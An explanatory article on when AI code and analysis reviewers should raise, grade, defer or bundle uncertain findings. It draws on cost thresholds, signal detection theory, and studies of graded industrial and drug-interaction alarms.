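# Graded, deferred and confidence-labelled objections from AI reviewers

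## The choice between objecting and staying silent

An AI reviewer is a system, usually a large language model with access to files and tools, that looks for flaws in work such as a code change, a scientific paper, a research plan or a statistical analysis. The reader is the person or AI agent who receives the results and has to act on them. A finding is any possible flaw that the reviewer notices, whether or not it tells the reader. Many findings are uncertain, and the reviewer has to choose whether to raise each one or stay silent.

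Suppose a hospital analyst asks an AI assistant to check a script before the results go to a committee. The script is meant to follow patients newly diagnosed with diabetes, but it selects them by visit date. The assistant suspects it should use the diagnosis date, which would change who is in the group and therefore every number in the report. Reading more of the code won't settle the question, because the study protocol is not among the files and the analyst may have had a reason for using visits. If the assistant stays silent and the script is wrong, the analyst will discover the mistake later and spend two hours redoing the tables. If the assistant objects and the script is right, the analyst will spend ten minutes checking the protocol and some more time getting back to work.

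The analyst is fictional, but *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists this confusion of dates among the failures that look like normal results. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that an agent called DS-STAR made 405 silent errors, meaning plausible but wrong outputs, in 1,054 data-analysis tasks. A reviewer can confirm some silent errors itself. In one case from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a simple rule about row counts caught a faulty merge that had inflated a table 260 times over without raising an error. But the assistant can't use a rule like that to work out which date the analyst meant.

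An AI reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false objection is a reported finding that is wrong or does not matter for the work. A missed flaw is a real flaw that the reader never learns of or never acts on. Silence rules out false objections, and reporting every suspicion minimizes missed flaws. To keep both errors low, the reviewer needs to report a finding only when its probability of being right is above a threshold. Lowering that threshold leads it to report more real flaws but also more false objections.

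Precision is the share of a reviewer's reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports. Code review offers the most data on both, because programmers usually propose code changes as pull requests, which are reviewed before merging, and public pull requests record each comment and what the programmer did next. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, used these records to compare 15 AI review tools, counting a comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. Cubic Dev AI had the highest precision, 75.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, 49.9%, but was not among the five most precise tools. Tools that commented more aggressively covered more issues but also made more suggestions that developers ignored. Greptile ranked second on precision but fell outside the top five on F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally.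 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test of usefulness scores a comment that the developer valued but chose not to act on the same as a wrong one.

Precision and recall also give every finding the same weight, whether it is a crash or a typo. To set a sensible threshold, a reviewer needs to know how much harm a missed problem or a false objection would do as well.

### A threshold from costs

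Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described how OpenAI trained the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Their December 2025 post gives an expression for what a finding should maximise: the chance of being right times the cost saved, minus the cost of human verification, minus the chance of being wrong times the cost of a false alarm. With *p* for the chance of being right, *S* for the saving, *V* for verification and *F* for the false alarm, the value of raising a finding is

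*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

Verification carries no probability, because the reader has to check the finding before knowing whether it is right. *F* is whatever damage a wrong finding does on top of that check: a needless change to the work, a lost train of thought, a little less trust in the next comment. Silence counts as zero, since nobody checks anything and nobody saves anything. Raising the finding therefore beats silence when the expression is positive. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, and so

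*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

The hospital script example uses *V* = 10 minutes and *F* = 20 minutes. The value of *F* is an assumption, but the value of *V* has some support. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who said that one look at one alarm from a static analysis tool, a program that scans code for bugs without running it, takes about ten minutes.

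The analyst would lose 120 minutes to the wrong date, so the assistant should object if the probability that it is right is above 30/140, or about 0.21, even if it thinks it is probably mistaken. At a probability of 0.3, objecting saves an average of 36 − 10 − 14 = 12 minutes.

Suppose the assistant also notices a misspelt column label, a nit (a minor issue that need not hold up the work), and that fixing it now would save five minutes. The threshold is then 30/25, or 1.2, which no probability can reach. Even if the assistant is certain, the analyst would take ten minutes to check a finding that saves five. A finding that takes longer to check than it saves is not worth raising on its own. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, where a correct remark may have negative value. But *V*, like *S*, depends on the finding, and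 a typo may take far less than ten minutes to check. If it takes one minute, the threshold falls to 21/25, or 0.84, and a confident reviewer may mention it.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming e-mail and offered to open the user's calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the help or does not) and found the probability of the user wanting help at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. OpenAI's expression is the special case in which not acting is worth zero whether or not the user wants help. In the general form, the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help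 fails to come. LookOut's users could set either the values or the threshold directly.

### Why one fixed threshold fails

A developer could skip this calculation and tell the reviewer to report any flaw that is more likely than not to be real. With the figures above, that threshold of 0.5 is right for flaws worth 40 minutes and wrong for the others. The assistant would stay silent about the date at a probability of 0.3, forgoing an average gain of 12 minutes. It would report the misspelt label at 0.95, losing the analyst about 6 minutes on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 would get the date reported, but the assistant would then also report a flaw worth 40 minutes at a probability of 0.3, for an average loss of 12 minutes. As long as *S* varies between findings, any single threshold will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

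The time an objection takes the reader also varies, and the reviewer mostly cannot see it. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled thinking some of the reviewer's comments on old code were wrong, and finding out only after an hour of digging that they were right. An analyst who wrote the protocol might settle the question about dates in two minutes. The table gives the threshold for three such readers, with all times in minutes.

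| Saving if the flaw is real | Quick check (*V* = 2, *F* = 5) | Ten-minute check (*V* = 10, *F* = 20) | One-hour check (*V* = 60, *F* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | never | never |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.50 | never |
| 120 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

For the same flaw worth 120 minutes, the right threshold is 0.06 for one reader and 0.57 for another.

Even the saving may depend on something that only the reader's team knows. Renaming a field in a program's output can break other software that relies on the old name, even though the change looks routine. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, described how OpenAI put such knowledge into a file of rules for the reviewer. In the main test, the reviewer recovered 98% of the findings that the rules called for, against 58.3% without the rules. Broad instructions easily created noise, so Srikanth recommends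 having few rules, each with a narrow scope. A team can also adjust which findings meet the cut-off for posting. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Codex posts only findings of the two top priorities, P0 and P1, but OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* suggests that a team that cares about typos in its documentation tell the reviewer to treat them as P1.

Where nobody has stated the costs, a probability alone does not justify any action. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small open models notice when costs are missing. Each decision had two options, and the threshold for acting was the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly holding back. (Substituting *V* + *F* for the first cost and *S* − *V* for the second gives the reviewer's threshold again.) In half of the cases,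 one or both costs were replaced with irrelevant text. When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85 and 99.7%. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the low figures are weak evidence about the strongest reviewers of 2026. The untrained models also changed their probabilities once costs appeared in the prompt, although the evidence was the same. This is perhaps more worrying, because a reviewer with that habit would report a different chance of being right when only the stakes had changed.

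A threshold computed from costs can also do worse than a crude fixed one when the reviewer's probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that offers unrequested help when the chance that the user will accept it exceeds a cost-based threshold. In one comparison using uncalibrated estimates, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 of 81%, while a threshold computed from the two costs reached 47%. The full system, with training aimed at calibration, reached 87%.

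### Why OpenAI favoured precision

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer in return for a cleaner signal. The main reason Trębacz and colleagues give is that defences often fail because they are so impractical that people stop using them. Developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and then they miss even the real flaws it finds. *F* in the expression therefore has to cover more than the minutes lost today, because each false objection makes the reader a little more likely to skip the next real finding. If that raises *F* from 20 to 60, the threshold for the hospital script nearly doubles, from 0.21 to 0.39.

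According to the post, many apparent issues are also false alarms or misreadings of what the user intended. Access to the whole repository helps more with false alarms than with misreadings, since the developer's intentions are often not written down anywhere. The argument that noise erodes trust is plausible, and the company making it had watched its own developers use the tool (they changed their code after about half of its comments), but the post does not measure how much noise it takes to drive people away.

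The tradeoff between precision and recall is also not fixed. The same model traded one for the other depending on whether it was told to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. Repository access and the ability to run code improved both measures. Some false objections therefore result from too little information, and a reviewer that can investigate further can reduce them without missing more flaws.

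In other settings, catching more mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it accepts over-sensitive automatic checks in order to catch more mistakes, since no developer has to read every alarm. Tencent prefers recall even though people check the alarms. In the dataset that Du and colleagues collected there, 328 of 433 alarms were false. A second person re-examines every alarm that the first one dismisses, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes to check and a real one 10, or about 72 minutes of checking for each real bug. Du and colleagues regard much of this effort as waste, and they put the true rate of false alarms above 90%, which would mean more than three hours per bug. Whether that is too much depends on what a bug costs when it reaches a large advertising system, which Du and colleagues do not report.

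Under all of these policies, the reviewer can only raise a finding or drop it. Horvitz's program could also ask the user or wait for a less distracting moment. AI reviewers have comparable options, which can help as long as the reader treats different grades of concern differently. In labelling, the reviewer raises a concern with a severity label for how much harm the flaw would do if real, a confidence label for how likely it is to be real, or both. In parking, the reviewer records a concern now and leaves it to be examined later, such as when the study protocol becomes available. In bundling, the reviewer delivers several minor findings together in one list, comment or count, so that a misspelt label does not need its own interruption.

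## What several grades can add to a single threshold

A reviewer that grades each finding lets the reader share in choosing the threshold. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions based on noisy evidence, helps work out what the reader can gain from this.

### Evidence and cut-offs

Airport security officers who inspect X-ray images of bags have much the same problem as a code reviewer. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) give the standard account in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Each image gives the officer stronger or weaker evidence that the bag holds a prohibited item. Bags with a knife produce stronger evidence on average than harmless bags, but the two ranges overlap, so the officer has to pick a cut-off and send every bag above it for a search. A lower cut-off raises both the hit rate, which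 is the share of dangerous bags searched, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless bags searched.

A reviewer's hit rate is its recall. Its false alarm rate is the share of all harmless suspicions that it reports, whereas its precision is the share of its reported findings that are real problems.

The most common model has two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for real ones. The distance between their peaks in standard deviations, written *d′*, measures the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart. If *d′* is 1, a cut-off halfway between the peaks gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms. Raising the cut-off one standard deviation from the midpoint gives 31% hits and 7% false alarms, and lowering it by the same amount gives 93% and 69%. Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.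 A better reviewer has a higher curve, while a reviewer that only becomes more ready to object moves along the same curve.

The best point on the curve depends on costs and on how common real flaws are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the flaw is real than if it is not:

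β\* = (1 − *P*) / *P* × (net cost of a false alarm) / (net cost of a miss)

*P* is the share of suspicions that are real. In the hospital example, a false objection wastes 30 minutes. A miss causes a net loss of 110 minutes, which is the 120 minutes lost minus the 10 that checking would have taken. If one suspicion in ten is real, β\* is 9 × 30/110, or about 2.5. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.21, because evidence of that strength raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.21.

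A rating scale records several cut-offs at once. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* describes judges who taste food for rancidity. A judge who reports rancidity also says whether they are "absolutely sure", "maybe sure" or "only guessing". Counting only the "absolutely sure" answers gives the hits and false alarms of a strict judge, and counting all three gives those of a very lax judge. A scale with *k* categories yields *k* − 1 points on the curve. A reviewer that marks findings high, medium or low and omits the rest has four categories, so its reader can choose among three cut-offs.

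Grades also make reviewers easier to compare. When Sterchi and colleagues had 31 officers search more liberally, *d′* fell, although the officers had presumably not become less able. The equal-width model was wrong for this task, perhaps because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, as is surely true of bugs. A single pair of rates can therefore make a reviewer look weaker when it has only lowered its cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of code review tools gives one pair of precision and recall figures for each tool, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between CodeRabbit and Cubic Dev AI comes from ability and how much from the cut-off.

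### Why a finer report should not hurt

If a reviewer grades its findings high, medium or low, a reader can always ignore the grades and recover the undivided list the reviewer could have given instead. The reader can therefore respond in any way the list would have allowed, and the grades may help them find a better response.

This is the easy half of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it as the equivalence of three conditions: (1) report B is a noisy version of report A, where merging grades counts as noise; (2) every strategy available with B is also available with A; and (3) every rational decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and however they weigh different errors. The harder half is that the third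 condition implies the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) also showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as a flaw being real or not, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. The better report is the one whose ROC curve is nowhere lower.

So if reading the finer report takes no extra time or effort, a reader who knows what the grades mean and acts sensibly on them will do at least as well with it as with the coarser one. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement, though. If the reader would check both the high and the medium findings in full anyway, the distinction between them does not help.

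### Where the guarantee breaks

The theorem assumes that the reader picks the best action at every probability. Many readers instead follow a rule, such as a team policy of ignoring any finding that is less likely than not to be real. Suppose there are 20 findings, ten with a probability of 0.8 and ten with 0.3, and each would save 120 minutes if real. As before, checking a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. Without grades, the reader knows only that 55% of findings prove right, so they check all 20 and gain 940 minutes on average. With grades, they follow the policy and ignore the weaker ten, which reduces the average gain to 820 minutes.

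Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, prove when this can happen. When the expected loss under the reader's rule is plotted against the probability that the finding is real, more information is certain not to hurt if and only if the curve is concave. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Under the team policy, the expected loss climbs until the probability reaches 0.5 and then drops suddenly because the reader starts checking, so the curve is not concave. A reviewer that knew of the policy would do better to leave the grades off, even though its beliefs and aims had not changed.

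Wrong grades do harm only if the reader believes them. If 40% of the findings labelled 90% prove real, and the reader has learned this, the label is as useful as an accurate label of 40%. But if the reader believes a label of 40% when the true rate is 10%, they lose an average of 16 minutes per check in the hospital example.

Even accurate confidence values can be hard to use. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations the best policy is to trust some lower-confidence predictions more than higher-confidence ones. This can happen because readers have information of their own. An analyst who chose visit dates on purpose should dismiss a high-confidence objection to them, but may still want to follow up a low-confidence one about a merge. Aligning the confidence values with the reader's own confidence solves this problem. Values are aligned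 if they are accurate within each group of cases about which the reader is equally sure, but a reviewer that has no information about the reader would struggle to achieve this.

Readers may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that the date is wrong, then notices an odd patient count that is three times likelier if it is. The chance rises to 50%. The assistant has flagged the date because of the same count, but the analyst treats the flag as separate evidence and raises the chance to 75%. Rewriting the script without opening the protocol may then seem reasonable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. In the model, AI advice helps when the information it adds outweighs the damage from misusing it. When the person and the AI know mostly different things, even a person who double-counts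 gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong one improves them. With high overlap, a person using the advice never does better than whichever of the two is better alone. A reviewer that reads only the files the author has just read may well have high overlap with the author.

Reading objections also takes time. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning sender who gives information to someone who finds it an effort to process and may ignore parts of it. Full information is always best when there is only one issue, but with several, the sender may do better to withhold some information so that the receiver attends to the rest. One finding that is either real or not is a single issue, but a list of 40 is not. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, gives the example of a teacher preparing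 a student for an exam on statements that are true, false or uncertain. When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false statements as uncertain, because the student then learns more of what matters for the score.

The teacher in this model cares about the score, not the student's effort. A teacher who weighed effort as the student does would have no reason to hold anything back, since the student can ignore any part without any effort. But someone reading a review has to look at a finding, or at least its label, before skipping it.

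### A detector followed by a person

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied alarms in places such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alert and a human operator decides whether it is right. They modelled the monitor and the operator as detectors with noisy, partly overlapping information. Designers usually set the alarm's cut-off to get the best hit and false alarm rates from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the alarm and the operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

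A false alarm is very expensive if it shuts down a plant by itself, but takes only a few minutes to deal with if an operator looks first. An alarm that goes to an operator can therefore be set to go off on weaker evidence. But each extra alarm leaves less time for the others, and an operator with too many will check them badly or not at all.

Human reviewers add errors too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team in which analysts review as many alerts as they have time for and the system acts on the rest by itself. In this model, more review always reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce the number of attacks caught, because an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks will dismiss 10% of those the system had correctly flagged.

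Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for a person who looks at every case and also gets a yes-or-no alert, assuming that the two make their errors independently. If both have a *d′* of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3, provided the person demands less evidence after an alert and more after silence. If the aid passed on the full strength of its evidence, the pair could reach √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. With a cut-off halfway between the peaks, these values mean that the person is right in 69% of cases alone, 74% with the alert and 76% with the full evidence. A scale with a few grades would fall somewhere between the last two, so in this model most of the benefit comes from having an alert at all. The model does not describe a reader who never looks at the cases left out of a report, because that reader cannot catch a problem the aid missed.

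People also need to trust an AI about as much as its ability warrants. Meyer and Kuchar show that a person who relies too much on a weak aid can do worse than they would alone, and that a person who relies too little on a strong aid can make the pair do worse than the aid would alone. The danger is greatest when the person and the aid differ a lot in ability, and it disappears when they are similar. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats deciding whether to accept advice as a detection task of its own and reaches a compatible result: a bias towards accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

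### Two thresholds instead of one

The middle grade can also change what the reviewer does. Horvitz's scheme for the LookOut e-mail program adds a third option, asking the user, to the choice between acting and doing nothing. Asking annoys the user less than acting when help is unwanted, but it is also less useful when help is wanted. The value of asking therefore rises more slowly than the value of acting as the user becomes more likely to want help. If asking is the best option over some range of probabilities, there are two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. LookOut also made its questions easy to ignore. If the user did not reply, it apologised and disappeared after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

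The assistant with the hospital script could likewise ask, "Did you mean to select by visit date?" Suppose the analyst can answer from memory in four minutes but, because memory is sometimes wrong, the question saves on average only 80 of the 120 minutes when the flaw is real. The question is then worth 80*p* − 4 minutes, compared with 140*p* − 30 for a full objection. Asking is better than silence when *p* is above 0.05, and objecting is better than asking when *p* is above 0.43. At a probability of 0.3, a full objection gains 12 minutes and a question gains 20. At 0.1, an objection loses 16 minutes and a question gains four.

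A middle option is not always worth having. At the old threshold of 0.21, where objecting and silence are equally good, asking the question saves 17 minutes before subtracting the time the analyst spends answering. If answering takes longer than that, the assistant should never ask it.

### A hundred findings

Suppose a reviewer has 100 findings and gives each a well-calibrated probability of being real. Ten findings have a probability of 0.9, 30 have 0.4 and 60 have 0.05. On average, 9 + 12 + 3 = 24 of them are real. The reviewer can report the top group, the top two groups or everything, with a grade on each finding.

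The table compares three readers. The first spends ten minutes checking each finding, which always settles whether it is real. The second does this only for top-grade findings and takes half a minute to skip each of the others. The third gives top-grade findings the full check, middle-grade findings a four-minute check that catches 80% of real flaws, and bottom-grade findings a one-minute look that catches a third of them. The times and catch rates are invented for illustration.

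| Reader | Groups reported | Real flaws found | False objections checked | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | Top | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| | Top two | 21 | 19 | 400 |
| | All | 24 | 76 | 1,000 |
| Checks the top grade only | Top | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| | Top two | 9 | 1 | 115 |
| | All | 9 | 1 | 145 |
| Varies the depth | Top | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| | Top two | 18.6 | 19 | 220 |
| | All | 19.6 | 76 | 280 |

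The reader who checks everything gets no use out of the grades, and spends 25 minutes per real flaw in the middle group and 200 in the bottom group. The reader who checks only the top grade is best off with the shortest report, because a longer one only adds objections to skip. This reader misses the 15 real flaws in the lower groups whether or not the reviewer reports them.

The benefit of varying the depth of the checks depends on how much catching a flaw is worth. Shorter checks of the middle group save 180 minutes but miss 2.4 real flaws, so they are worthwhile only if catching a flaw is worth less than 75 minutes. For flaws like the one in the hospital script, worth 120 minutes each, the reader should check the middle group in full, and the grade would help only by identifying the bottom group, which the reader could glance at or skip.

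Grades improve on a well-chosen cut-off only if they lead the reader to make a decision that the reviewer could not have made for them. This can happen when the reader knows better than the reviewer how much time is at stake. Suppose the reviewer guesses that catching a real flaw saves 60 minutes, and therefore reports only the top two groups, without grades. The next table compares the net minutes saved by that report and by a graded report of all 100 findings, assuming that each reader fully checks every finding worth checking and that false objections do no harm beyond the time they take.

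| What a real flaw is worth to the reader | Top two groups, no grades | All 100, graded, in mixed order | All 100, sorted by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 35 | 80 |
| 60 minutes | 860 | 830 | 860 |
| 300 minutes | 5,900 | 6,200 | 6,200 |

Grades help only the readers for whom the reviewer guessed wrong. For the others they add nothing, and if the findings are in mixed order, skipping takes half an hour. Sorting avoids this because a reader can stop at the first finding that is not worth checking. Even with sorting, the gain is easily lost. For the reader with 300-minute flaws, the bottom group adds 57 false objections, and if each does more than about five minutes of further damage, the 300-minute advantage is gone.

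The other case is a reader who knows the work better and so can check different grades in different ways. In the first table, the one-minute look at the bottom group finds one real flaw an hour. An author who remembers the study protocol well enough to recognise all three real flaws in that group would find one every 20 minutes. At that rate, it may be worth checking findings that the reviewer rates 95% likely to be wrong.

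## How people act on graded warnings

The readers in the tables above follow their rules exactly, but real people may not. Most of the evidence on how people respond to graded warnings comes from industrial alarms, drug warnings in hospitals and weather forecasts. Many of these warnings are false, and people learn to ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect when it follows from past false alarms, and alert fatigue when the number of warnings wears people down.

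### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A likelihood alarm has two or more levels of alert, each with a different chance of being right. In an early test by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), participants did a tracking task while watching four displayed numbers for a pattern that counted as a signal. A simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their mental load. But they tested only four people, and the graded alerts beat yes-or-no alerts only when the workload was high.

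Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. In one task, the students worked out how much of each chemical to order. In the other, an automatic system checked the quality of about six containers a minute, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one. They saw a coloured light and a short message, but not the underlying measurement. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. A correct order earned 1.5 points, and a missed fault or a needless repair lost 2.

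Each student had one of three alarms. Each alarm flagged 68 containers, about 29 of which were faulty. The yes-or-no alarm showed red for all 68. The three-stage alarm showed red for 16, with an 88% chance of a fault, and yellow for the other 52, with a 29% chance. The four-stage alarm split those 52 into 18 amber alerts, with a 50% chance, and 34 yellow ones, with an 18% chance. Before the test, the students practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after each mistake, and then learned the true percentages.

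The table shows how many alerts the students answered with a repair. The last two columns are estimates, which assume that a student who answered only some alerts of one colour picked them at random, since the student had no other information to choose by.

| Alarm | Alerts answered | Faults repaired (of 30) | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38 of 68 red | 16 | 22 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 17 | 11 |
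| Four-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

With the three-stage alarm, students answered every strong alert, and by this estimate they repaired about six real faults that they would have left alone with the yes-or-no alarm. But they also answered fewer of the weak alerts, so they missed about five that they would otherwise have repaired. The main benefit was that they made half as many needless repairs. The tests published by Wiczorek and colleagues likewise showed significantly fewer false alarms with both graded systems, but no significant difference in missed faults.

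Graded alarms can also reduce needless repairs while leaving more faults unrepaired. In an earlier experiment with the same three-stage alarm, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, participants responded to 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones, compared with about 70% of the alerts from a yes-or-no alarm. By the same method of estimation, the three-stage alarm would lead to 13 needless repairs instead of 27, and 18 or 19 repaired faults instead of 20.

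### One stricter threshold

Both kinds of mistake lost 2 points, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. Only 43% of the yes-or-no alarm's alerts were right, so the best policy was to ignore them all and accept 30 missed faults. Students instead responded to just over half of the alerts and made about 36 mistakes. People often respond to roughly the same share of alerts as the share that are real, a habit called probability matching, which does worse than choosing the more likely option every time.

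The best possible result with either graded alarm was about 18 mistakes. Students made about 23 with three stages and 19 with four. The fourth stage could not have helped a perfect decision-maker, since an amber alert was equally likely to be true or false, but it did help the students. They treated yellow almost like green and most amber alerts like red, so they hedged less.

If people reduce four grades to two, a yes-or-no alarm with its cut-off between yellow and amber should work just as well. The same three researchers later tested this with 60 students, adding a group with that stricter alarm. About 69% of its alerts were correct, and everyone in the group followed it so closely that they all had the same numbers of misses and false alarms. They missed significantly fewer faults than any other group, although their alarm gave no alert for about seven of the 30 faults, while the other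 groups' alarms gave none for only one. In the four-stage group, 10 of 14 people ignored most of the yellow alerts. That group still told faulty containers from sound ones better than the group with the loose yes-or-no alarm, but the three-stage group was not significantly better than the loose-alarm group.

This is strong evidence against grading warnings for its own sake. It agrees with the tables in the previous section, because the students had no information about the costs or the containers that the designers and the alarm lacked. The researchers still called the four-stage alarm a good compromise, because few designers will want to be responsible for an alarm that is built to miss dangers.

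Grades also don't make up for interrupting people too often. Colcombe ran four experiments in which participants did a tracking task or held information in memory while using a cockpit traffic display with an alarm. More false alarms made them worse at both tasks, and replacing two-stage alerts with three-stage ones did not offset the harm from a low alarm threshold.

### Drug alerts ranked by severity

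When a doctor orders a drug that interacts with another one the patient is taking, hospital software usually shows a warning. The doctor can accept it by dropping one of the drugs, or override it. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently by severity. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

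The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure how persuasive the label was, because the software refused the order until the doctor changed it (a "hard stop"). The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since clinicians accepted 29% of them with tiers and 10% without. But *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation of the same data, gives fewer interruptions as the likely reason for that difference. The hospital with tiers therefore had fewer interruptions as well as ranked alerts, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

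Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied the effects of replacing the drug-interaction alert system at a Boston hospital. In the old outpatient system, the most serious alerts were hard stops. Doctors could override the middle tier only by giving a reason, and the lowest tier was a line of text that needed no response. In May 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system that also had three tiers but distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. Every alert now interrupted doctors, and they could override any of them without giving a reason.

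Acceptance of the most serious alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of the middle tier from 29.3% to 7.5%. The very small gap between 8.4% and 7.5% is perhaps the best available measure of what a severity label does by itself in a busy clinic. The labels were used under bad conditions, though. Interrupting alerts had risen from about two per 100 orders to 11. They appeared when the doctor signed the orders, after most of the work was done, and the doctor could dismiss a whole batch with one click. The new system also flagged many more drug pairs, but that can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for pairs that both systems flagged. For citalopram with omeprazole, which was in the middle tier of both systems, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

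Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong tiers probably mattered most. They cite figures from Paterno and colleagues, which compare two hospitals over the same year. Wright and colleagues describe these figures as a change over time within one system, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

The Boston hospital then hid the lowest tier unless a doctor asked to see it. This halved the interaction alerts that interrupted doctors, but acceptance of the most serious ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Alert fatigue was therefore real, but halving the interruptions did little to undo its effects. Doctors may still have distrusted the alerts, or they may have been dismissing them for other reasons.

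A hospital in Baltimore went further and removed its middle tier, leaving only alerts for severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers five months on each side of the change. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. However, the number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175, while the total number of drug orders hardly changed. Doctors may not have become more attentive. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The old records did not separate the two grades, so this cannot be checked. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly, so showing fewer alerts did not make doctors take other warnings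 more seriously.

A higher acceptance rate can therefore coincide with more missed dangers. A team that removes its reviewer's medium-severity findings and sees the share of accepted comments rise could be making the same mistake. It should also count the useful findings it has lost.

### Overrides that are not misses

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The two most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in most overrides, doctors said they would follow the advice. The reasons show only what doctors said they would do, and some may have picked the quickest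 option on the list.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers alerts at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe, its top grade. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, and doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 1,100 of the roughly 34,000 overrides called for a change. The doctors were right to dismiss most of the top-grade alerts, but they still missed a substantial number of real problems. A single combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for almost half of the alerts in that grade.

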